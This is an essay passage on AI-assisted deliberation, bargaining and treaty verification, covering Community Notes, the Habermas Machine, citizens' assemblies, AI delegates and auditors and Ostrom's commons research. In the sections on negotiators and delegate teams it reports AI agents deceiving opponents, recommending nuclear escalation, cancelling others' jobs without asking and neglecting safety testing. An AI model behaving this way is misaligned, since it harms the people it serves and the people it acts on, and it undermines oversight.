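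predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates every term by looking for values that come close to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the program attributes praise to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note normally appears in public only if its estimated helpfulness reaches about 0.4.

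Suppose the baseline is 0.5, everyone is equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If the left rates a note 1 and the right rates it 0, a note viewpoint of −0.5 explains every rating, so the note's helpfulness is zero. Its helpfulness would still be zero if nine in ten raters were on the left and the average rating was 0.9. If both sides give an average rating of 0.95, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so helpfulness is about 0.45 and the note appears.

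If only people on the left rate the note, and they all give it 1, the program divides the extra half point between helpfulness and viewpoint. Because the penalty on helpfulness is heavier, the split with the lowest total penalty gives helpfulness only about 0.08. The note stays hidden until people with a different viewpoint also support it.

The notes that do appear seem to work. Researchers at the University of Washington estimated in 2025 that a note cut further reposts by 46%. But an analysis that year found that more than 90% of notes never appeared, and notes on the most divisive subjects are the least likely to appear because they need cross-party support. An uncorrected false post usually does limited damage, but a rule requiring both sides to agree before anything is done would let a race to build a dangerous technology continue.

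### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator drafts statements or deals meant to be acceptable to people who disagree. The most thoroughly tested one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

One language model reads the opinions and drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements for the group. A second model uses what each member wrote to predict how much that member would like each candidate, and turns the predictions into rankings. The system then holds a simulated election with these rankings as the votes. The members see the top candidates, rank them themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms and runs the same election again. Finally, the members choose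 between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Suppose two members of a group of five want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one would prefer a trial in local elections. If the trial is everyone else's second choice, it beats either alternative by three votes to two, although only one person ranked it first. Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the method then gives more weight to the larger victories.

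A majority can still get its way. If three of the five ranked lowering the voting age first, it would win however much the other two hated it. Designers could choose a different rule. Tessler and colleagues describe an earlier version of the system that was tested with rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. But those rules depended on how strongly people felt, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

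### What the experiments found

The original experiments, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, involved 5,734 people in Britain. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points on average. On an evenly split question, that is equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides.

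These effects are modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine's larger advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds while the human mediators needed several minutes. The results also held in a sample chosen to represent the British population. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

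Later work has mostly examined whether such a system deserves public trust. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the machine, acknowledge that a language model doesn't follow fixed rules that participants can inspect. They propose combining a transparent voting rule with tools that monitor the models. For *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum held five workshops with 35 participants from civic organisations, who also worried about transparency and wanted to see how a process had reached its results and how those results affected policy.

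Another worry is that a government could use the simulated election instead of consulting people. An essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticises AI simulations that replace real participation. In the Habermas Machine, the predictions only select which drafts people see, and people can reject those drafts. People seem to value taking part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 746 people, most of whom preferred joining a discussion themselves to having an AI delegate speak for them.

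### From recommendations to law

Taiwan has done more than any other country to connect online deliberation to lawmaking. In 2014, students occupied its parliament to protest against a trade agreement with China. Volunteer programmers then worked with the government to create vTaiwan, a process that combined Polis with public meetings between officials, companies and citizens.

Its best-known case, in 2015, concerned Uber. The votes on Polis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, but both groups wanted passengers to be insured and taxis to improve. The government's new rules in 2016 let licensed taxis operate through apps, in line with much of what the groups had agreed on. But Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after heavy fines, returned two months later with licensed rental cars, and faced tighter rules again in 2019.

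Other vTaiwan discussions led to no action. One, about selling alcohol online, produced a workable compromise in which buyers would collect their orders from shops that checked their age, but parliament did not pass it. Organisers have often reported that about 80% of the first 26 cases led to government action, which includes much more than new laws. Ministers were never obliged to accept the results, and vTaiwan became less active after its early successes.

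A later assembly had faster results. In March 2024, after text messages went to 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers, 447 people met in online video rooms to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. That July, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements. The assembly probably helped, but the government already wanted to act, and few voters would defend fraud. People could also already see the harm, which made it much easier to act on than most long-run risks.

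France's climate convention is a better test, since its recommendations would have imposed costs. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three of the 149 they made. The climate law that followed in 2021 weakened many of the others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

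Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect, partly because it led to a binding vote. Its members recommended removing the constitutional ban, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters voted to remove it in 2018. The referendum gave the decision an authority the assembly alone lacked, and made it politically very difficult for ministers to ignore.

Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly on AI in spring 2026. *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County* (Sanford, 2026) traces the idea partly to local journalism. Over three weekends, 29 randomly selected residents spent about 40 hours considering how the county should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Barrett and Greene report that the organisers offered each resident $500. That is about $12.50 an hour, below the state's minimum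 wage, so some people may still have been unable to afford to take part.

Snohomish County residents made 35 recommendations on matters such as privacy and human oversight. County councillors said they would consider making them law, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The council can do this because it controls its own offices, but it doesn't control the companies that build the most powerful models.

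### An assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Their essay appeared on 23 September, shortly after the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace. They argue that the companies can't slow down by themselves because American companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. The companies and their allies in government cite the Chinese threat as the main reason to avoid binding rules, so ending the race between the countries would also remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

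Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, which would make a world government unnecessary. The parties would need a way to check that the others are keeping to an agreement, and a witness they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but evaluators hired by a company, using danger levels that the company set, can't reassure its rivals. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

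Ordinary people can't inspect a data centre, so such an assembly would still need evaluators. But the assembly could choose them, set the danger levels and receive their reports in public. This would directly address the problem that the companies currently write their own tests.

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) presented a global citizens' assembly as a counterweight to national rivalry. In 2026 a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI was trying to bring such assemblies into international talks.

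A month before the joint proposal, Landemore (2026) described in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* how a worldwide process could begin quickly. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft online, with AI helping to run the discussions. If time allowed, national assemblies and referendums would follow, and a global assembly would approve, change or replace the result.

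Companies have already tried parts of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide an AI model, and the resulting model was less biased in some respects. But Landemore also points out that a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the new principles Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic had sponsored a successful consultation but did not feel obliged to hold another.

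### Why the powers might not listen

Landemore expects the principles to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than a binding treaty. No court can enforce the declaration, but campaigners and governments cite it against those who violate it. A country that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and favourable deals on computer chips. Landemore concedes that many signatories to the declaration violate it every day.

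An obvious objection is that the United States and China could ignore all this. Losing access to chips would matter most, but that threat would have little force against the United States, because it and its partners control much of the supply of advanced chips. The United States has also restricted chip sales to China for years without stopping Chinese AI companies.

Public opinion has not moved the American government either. In five polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration rejected a slowdown, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). Unlike a poll, an assembly could produce a specific rule, explain why people from many countries supported it, and give candidates a text to accept or reject. That might matter in an American election, but it would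 matter less in China, where voters can't remove the government.

Recruiting an assembly that both China and the United States trust would also be difficult. An assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. American politicians could say it barely represented their country. They could also doubt whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with Beijing, since the organisers would need its permission to recruit them.

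International norms can influence powers that never accept them. The United States, China and Russia did not join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet the legal trade in them almost disappeared. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they wanted mines for their own defence. The norm was weakest among countries that had come to see a neighbour as a serious threat, and Washington and Beijing already see each other as serious threats.

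In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) offers the Montreal Protocol as a more hopeful precedent. Companies were slow to replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer until the treaty set a date for ending their use. This supports Tang's argument that voluntary promises need shared rules behind them. But governments negotiated those rules, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A citizens' assembly could only recommend such terms.

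Tang also wants a selective slowdown. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang suggests that safe and useful tools such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move to them from systems nobody understands. This would be easier to accept than a general slowdown because governments would give up less, but inspectors would have a harder job because the same chips can run both kinds of system.

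If the race is a stag hunt, an assembly could help by making one rule the obvious choice and by overseeing the people who check compliance. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the assembly would have to make racing less attractive, which it has very little power to do.

An assembly could be more useful within a country whose government has agreed to listen. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could set limits on emergency powers in advance. For example, an assembly could decide that ministers may shut down a dangerous AI system for 30 days but need parliament's approval to extend the shutdown. Ministers could then use the rule within an hour, even if the citizens had spent months deliberating on it.

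### Minorities, losers and formal decisions

Language models learn from text in which minority views are scarce, and Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that the models' summaries often under-represent these views too. A global consultation would face another bias. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

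Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's initial statements weighted minority and majority opinions in proportion to their size, and that its revised statements, written after a round of criticism, gave minorities more than their share. But one dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group, while 500 people who share an objection in a consultation of 100,000 are only 0.5%, and a one-page summary could easily omit their objection. Reporting results separately by region, as Landemore suggests, would help if the dissenters lived in the same place. Publishing all the contributions would let anyone check what the summary left out.

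A fair summary doesn't guarantee that the losing side will accept the decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a way to encourage acceptance with 181 people recruited online. An AI interviewer asked some of the participants about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. Some participants then explored a map of other people's predicted opinions, where they could hear recordings of the experiences behind those opinions. All participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the map considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more than those who had not.

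The result is encouraging, but the decisions had no consequences. Someone who loses a job to a new safety rule may be much less forgiving. The map also didn't consistently make people more willing to talk to those they disagreed with, and it sometimes drew attention to their divisions. Tools like this could make people more content with a bad decision, so a government shouldn't treat a rise in trust as proof that it chose well.

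In 2024 the philosopher Seth Lazar and his co-author Lorenzo Manuali objected more broadly to using language models in formal democratic decisions, though they argued that the models could still help citizens to find information, organise and hold leaders to account. On this view, a fair procedure has value beyond the quality of its results, because it requires people to listen to each other and treat each other as equals. A model may produce a sensible summary of a million opinions without any of the people who hold them having listened to each other.

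Enríquez and colleagues accept this limit and think AI can respect it by helping people deliberate without reaching conclusions for them. But summarising is already a form of influence, a complaint that participants in the Seoul workshop made about an AI interviewer. A reasonable compromise would let AI draft statements for an assembly whose members could read the original contributions and change or reject the text. Sending an AI summary directly to a minister as the will of the people would be much riskier.

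### Does deliberation favour the future?

There is some evidence that deliberation makes people more willing to pay for long-term benefits. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas invited random samples of their customers to spend a weekend discussing the state's energy supply. On average, the share willing to pay more on their monthly bills for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies invested in wind power, and a 1999 state law required more of it. In 2021, Fishkin's team brought 962 Americans together online to discuss climate policy. Their views changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, mostly towards stronger action.

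These participants learned about costs and technologies from experts, and some may have decided that wind power was a better bargain than they had thought, without coming to care more about the future. Renewable energy also brings cleaner air now. Whether participants came to care more about the future may not matter much for policy, since much of voters' apparent impatience comes from doubt that a policy will deliver. Deliberation can reduce that doubt by helping people understand how a policy would work, but it can't ensure that the next government will keep the policy.

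The Future Design experiment in Japan, a more direct test, suggests that discussion alone is not enough. Most groups without a representative for future generations still took more for themselves after discussing the choice.

Bridging software has the same limitation. Polis rewards agreement among groups of voters, and people born in 2150 cannot vote. A plan to borrow money now and leave the debt to later generations could score well with every living group. The designers could add a group of proxies for future people. If only 10% of the proxies agreed with a statement that had scored 0.42 without them, its score would fall to 0.04. The proxies would have close to a veto, even though nobody can check that they represent future people correctly.

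## AI negotiators and the checking of agreements

Many deals that would benefit everyone involved never happen. Suppose a chemical plant could filter its waste for $2 million a year, and the 10,000 people downstream would together pay $3 million for cleaner water. Bringing all of them into one negotiation might cost more than the $1 million gain. The plant might claim that the filter costs $2.9 million while the residents claim to value it at $2.1 million, and both might hold out too long for a better price. Even if they agreed on a price, the residents couldn't tell whether the plant was switching the filter off at night.

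The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. AI could make the talks much cheaper and help check whether promises are kept, wherever there is evidence. But it can do much less to change people's reasons for hiding what they want.

### Delegates, arbiters and auditors

An AI delegate is an AI system that speaks or bargains for one person or organisation. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of designs from the research group Forethought, describes delegates that work through a neutral mediator. Each resident would tell a delegate what matters to her, and it would ask her questions only when it was unsure. The mediator could learn in confidence that the plant would accept $2.1 million, search for terms everyone would like, and send a proposal back through the delegates.

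Forethought also wants disputes to be cheap to settle, because nobody will spend $50,000 on lawyers to enforce a $5,000 promise. The parties would choose an AI adjudicator in advance and confirm that it had understood their contract. In a dispute, the adjudicator would collect records, interview both sides and explain its decision. Money held in escrow would then go to the winner automatically. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or more for a human one.

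For confidential monitoring, the plant and the residents would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether the filter ran every night. The auditor would read all the plant's records and request anything that seemed missing. It would report its answers, with an estimate of how likely it was to have seen everything. Its operators would then delete the plant's data. The residents would find out whether the plant had kept to the deal but learn nothing about its chemical recipes.

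Forethought thinks people could try automated negotiation now on small matters, such as office temperature. The security needed for high-stakes deals doesn't exist yet, and AI systems still struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. Confidential monitoring is among the hardest of the designs because it is useful only if it is extremely reliable.

### Coasean bargaining at scale

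Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines delegates making such deals all day. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the delegate of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery truck's delegate then either pays the residents or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour goes into labour, the price drops to zero for her. Delegates could also organise 10,000 poor residents into a single bargaining group within moments, giving them some of the power that a large company has.

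One difficulty is that a resident may demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a voluntary club in which homeowners privately report the least they would accept, and software turns the reports into one offer to a developer. Because everyone receives the same price, he argues, owners gain nothing by exaggerating. But if every owner has to agree, the price must be high enough for the most reluctant one. Suppose nine owners would accept $50,000 each and the tenth wants $80,000. All ten get $80,000, and if the tenth claims $90,000, they all get $90,000, unless the developer walks away. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when every member of a group can veto a project, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even though the project is worth its cost.

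Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim, so that anyone who values a house at $10 million to block a development pays tax on $10 million. That would discourage exaggeration, but it needs an authority with the power to tax, so the arrangement would no longer be voluntary.

Readers who commented on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published the essay, pointed out that some friction is useful. For example, a job application that takes effort shows real interest, but AI lets people send out hundreds of tailored ones. Another reader thought the rich would have better agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably to stronger ones. Krier suggests that governments provide everyone with a basic delegate, much as they provide public defenders. That would help people who would otherwise have none,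 but people with stronger agents would still have an advantage. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve the interests of "shadow principals", such as developers and advertisers, alongside its user's.

Krier concedes that bargaining cannot put a price on catastrophe, the point that matters most for long-run risks. Someone planning to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, so Krier would have the state prohibit such dangers outright. That works within a country, but no state has authority over the United States and China.

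Easy bargaining also fails when each party gains by breaking the agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines companies that replace workers with AI even though this reduces demand for what other companies sell. It finds that free negotiation would change nothing, because each company would still do better by automating, and its rivals couldn't observe how much it had automated. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise helps only if others can check and enforce it.

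### The limit on any mediator

A theorem shows how much two parties can lose by hiding what they want, even with a perfect mediator. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each party knows only their own number. A sale is worthwhile if the value is higher than the cost, and the difference is the gain they can share. If every worthwhile sale took place, the gain would average 1/6 per negotiation, counting negotiations that end without a sale as zero.

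A mediator could ask the buyer what the item is worth to her and the seller what it costs, then set the price halfway between the two figures if the buyer's is higher. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 can gain by lying, even if the seller is honest. If the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer who claims a value of *r* has a chance *r* of a sale at an average price of 3*r*/4, so her expected gain is *r*(0.8 − 3*r*/4). She gains 0.16 on average by telling the truth and about 0.21, a third more, by claiming 0.53. The seller has the same reason to overstate the cost.

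When each side allows for the other's lies, the buyer does best to claim two thirds of her value plus 1/12, and the seller two thirds of the cost plus 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then claims about 0.62, while a seller with a cost of 0.6 claims 0.65, so the sale falls through even though it would have produced a gain of 0.2. Under these claims, a sale happens only if the buyer's true value exceeds the seller's true cost by at least 1/4.

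The scheme loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but captures about 84% of the possible gain, because the sales it loses are the least valuable ones. The probability density of a positive gap *g* is 1 − *g*, so small gaps are more common than large ones. The gain lost on gaps below one quarter is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1/4, which is 5/192. The full gain is 1/6, or 32/192, so the scheme captures 27/32 of it.

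Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other scheme can do better in this example, as long as both sides can walk away and nobody else contributes money. More generally, no such scheme can complete every worthwhile sale when the two sides' possible values overlap. Their proof covers every bargaining procedure, because a mediator could reproduce the results of any procedure by asking both sides for the truth and then applying their best strategies for them. It is therefore enough to study schemes in which both sides do best by telling the truth. In such a scheme, the buyer needs a good enough price to admit that she values the item highly, and the seller needs one to admit that the cost is low. If every worthwhile sale is to go through, these rewards add up to more than the sales can fund. In the example, an outsider would have to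 add an average of 1/6 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from the sales.

The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the mediator is, so a better AI system can't get around it. The size of the loss depends on what each side believes about the other. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best scheme always captures at least half of the possible gain, and in the worst cases barely more.

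The theorem assumes that neither side can prove its number, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University. If an auditor could confirm the seller's cost, the mediator could offer the item to the buyer at that price, and she would accept whenever the sale was worthwhile. If the auditor could confirm both numbers, the mediator could divide the gain equally. An AI auditor that reads confidential records could therefore achieve what a cleverer mediator could not. This would work well for the price of a filter, which appears on invoices. How much a government fears losing a race is harder to document, and the government would be least willing to show a rival's auditor the papers that come closest to documenting it.

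The same notes describe another solution, for cases where the two parties each own half of the item. A voluntary scheme can then capture the whole gain. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that value. Neither party knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so the temptations to overstate and understate the value cancel out. By analogy, countries may find it easier to agree on limits before they know who will be ahead, though it is already late for that in the AI race.

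### AI at the negotiating table

AI systems have negotiated well in games. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of *Diplomacy*, in which players form alliances by private message and often betray them, and scored more than twice as much as the average human player. In 2025 researchers at MIT reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators did better overall, while domineering ones were good at claiming a larger share. One entry tricked its opponents into revealing their strategies. Vulnerability to such tricks is a serious weakness in an AI negotiator that has been told the least its owner would accept.

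Automated bargaining can also break down for trivial reasons. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives an example in which one agent offers a discount after three refusals, but the other walks away after two. Few experiments have tested deals that bind the agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces such a test and describes contracts that AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves as largely unexplored.

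Diplomats used computers to find common ground long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, governments negotiating the Law of the Sea disagreed about how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. A computer model from MIT showed them how each proposal would affect a mine's profits and helped them reach a compromise. Delegates from many countries came to trust the model even though an American university had built it.

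Language models may be riskier advisers. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five of them in charge of simulated countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but in 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, found that newer ones differed considerably in how readily they recommended escalation. Two governments using different models could therefore get opposite advice about the same crisis.

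### A society of delegates

Even if everyone had a loyal delegate, the group could still do badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something scarce, such as computing time or appointments at a full clinic. The results below are for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could talk to each other.

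| Task | Measure of success | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients, with facts spread over several calls | Patient booked on time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

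The causes varied. In the computing task, agents in larger teams often did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. In another task, where agents placed group orders for food or travel, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent one person's special request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

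The remedies that worked also varied by task. Adding a leader improved the computing results, and in teams of four or eight, a leader told to rank jobs by value did better than the single shared agent. For group orders, letting only a leader check out was no better than running the task again. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped much more, rescuing 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 45% for a rerun. So a good shared rule can sometimes do the job of a central authority.

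Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that responsibility can disappear even when agents all want the same thing. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. When the task was recommending news articles, the same model's team was only three points less safe than the single agent, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of safety on another.

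Teams did worse than single agents in the sepsis task mainly because of diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the whole system, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it if they did notice. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to enforce them across the whole project.

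Neither study models world politics. The single agent in *Worse Together* received everyone's requests directly, whereas rival governments would have reason to mislead a shared agent and to fight over who ran it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only cooperative teams of Claude models. Even so, a society of delegates would probably need someone responsible for harms that no individual deal covers. For example, a million delegates could each negotiate a cheap electricity contract without checking whether the grid could meet the combined demand.

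Delegates built on the same model might also make the same mistake at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a task in which nine agents could finish all eight jobs only if at least two of them chose the less popular of two resources. None of the 24 groups succeeded when all nine agents saw the same number, but nine groups did when each agent saw a different number.

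### Checking an agreement on AI

Promises between states are worth little if nobody can check them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI would need answers to four questions.

| Question | What inspectors could use now | What is still missing |
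|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, satellite images and electricity use | A reliable count of smuggled chips |
| What are they doing? | Site visits, computer logs and interviews with staff | Proof that the logs are complete and true |
| What can the finished model do? | Tests by outside evaluators | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Is anything hidden? | Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Confidence about small secret sites |

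The largest training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report, would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, running at 40% of their top speed. Including cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. But if algorithms keep improving at the pace that is outdating the AI Act's threshold, the same result two years later would take about 3,600 chips drawing 5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. A limit on training would also miss any progress from running existing models for longer.

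Nuclear inspectors have worked on how to check a secret without learning it. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed a device that could measure the radiation from a warhead and show only a green or a red light. The host country had to be sure that the device wouldn't reveal secrets about the warhead, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host hadn't rigged it. An AI auditor would raise the same two concerns, and it would be much harder to examine than a radiation detector. One of Forethought's suggested projects is to find out whether two parties in a room with a computer can establish exactly what code it is running. Until that is possible, neither the United States nor China has much reason to trust an auditor that the other could have altered.

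The auditor would also need to be extremely accurate. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks a year and wrongly reports a violation in 1% of them, while only one violation is real. It would raise about ten false alarms for every true one. A company could investigate each of them calmly, but ten false accusations a year could wreck a treaty between two countries that already suspect each other.

A modest agreement looks feasible now. Governments could declare their largest data centres, admit human inspectors and outside evaluators, and ask questions through the incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up. AI could help by searching logs and satellite images for signs that inspectors should visit a site. This might be enough in a stag hunt, where each government prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, but not if a small hidden project could win the race.

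### Cartels and plotters

The same tools would help people whose cooperation harms everyone else. Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high also need to check on each other, and their cartels often collapse because each member can profit by quietly offering discounts. A confidential auditor could tell every member whether the others were keeping to the agreed price without showing anyone's sales records. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that landlords had used its product to share private data and push up rents. RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled the following year.

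Forethought also warns that confidential matchmaking services could help people organise coups. An officer who would join a plot only if enough others did takes a great risk by asking around, but such a service could identify willing officers without exposing them. It could do the same for citizens who wanted to protest against a dictator, so banning these services would protect bad governments as well as good ones.

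Forethought expects that careful work on these tools would do more good than harm, partly because others will build them anyway and partly because societies could use them to organise against plots, though it admits that this is an open question. The danger seems greatest when the existence of a deal is secret. After the secret treaties of the First World War, the League of Nations required its members to register their treaties, and the United Nations still does. Mediation services could similarly publish who had made a deal and what it concerned, keep the terms confidential, and let a court open the file if it suspected a crime. Plotters could still build their own service, but they would have to trust whoever built it.

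## Governance by many independent authorities

Farmers who share an irrigation canal also have to check that their neighbours keep their promises, and many communities have done so for generations without an inspector from the central government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that the people who use a resource can often protect it with rules of their own. Economists used to doubt this. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains by adding another cow, so the herd grows until it destroys the grass. The usual remedies were to divide such a resource into private property or to put a government in charge of it.

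### How communities share water and fish

Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and compared the few that recorded enough detail. Of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 (72%) performed well, compared with about 40% of the 12 run by governments. Of 44 groups of fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where. The samples are small, and governments may have taken on the more difficult canals, but these cases are enough to show that Hardin's herders are not typical.

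Ostrom first looked for specific rules that led to success and found none that worked everywhere. The institutions that lasted tended to meet eight broader conditions.

| Condition | What it could mean on a shared canal |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which fields may draw water |
| Rules that suit the place and share costs fairly | A farmer who takes more water does more of the repairs |
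| Users help to make the rules | Farmers vote on whose turn comes when |
| Monitors answer to the users | Farmers watch each other's gates or hire a guard |
| Penalties start small and grow | A thief gets a warning, then a fine, then loses a turn |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | The village meets that evening |
| The government respects the users' right to make rules | Officials don't overrule the village |
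| Large systems have several layers | Each branch canal runs itself and sends someone to a river council |

Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested these conditions, and about two thirds supported them.

These small penalties are milder than the ones game theorists often assume, such as the threat never to cooperate again after a single betrayal. Ostrom's team found no community that relied on that threat. A farmer who steals water to save a dying crop pays a fine and stays in the system. This makes sense because abandoning the canal to punish him would also ruin the people carrying out the threat.

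Few of these communities were entirely on their own. For her doctorate, Ostrom studied a basin near Los Angeles where wells had drawn out so much groundwater that seawater was seeping in. Cities and water companies agreed to pump less, but they relied on a court to make the agreement binding and on state law to set up a district to refill the basin. The United States and China have no such court above them, and small penalties are little use if the first serious violation could decide the race.

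### From canals to the climate

In polycentric governance, many overlapping authorities act independently and adjust to one another. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American cities where dozens of separate agencies provided public services and reformers wanted to merge them. In the 1970s, a team led by his wife, Elinor, compared police departments and found no case in which a large, centralised department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods. But some services did benefit from scale, and areas with only a few crime laboratories were more efficient.

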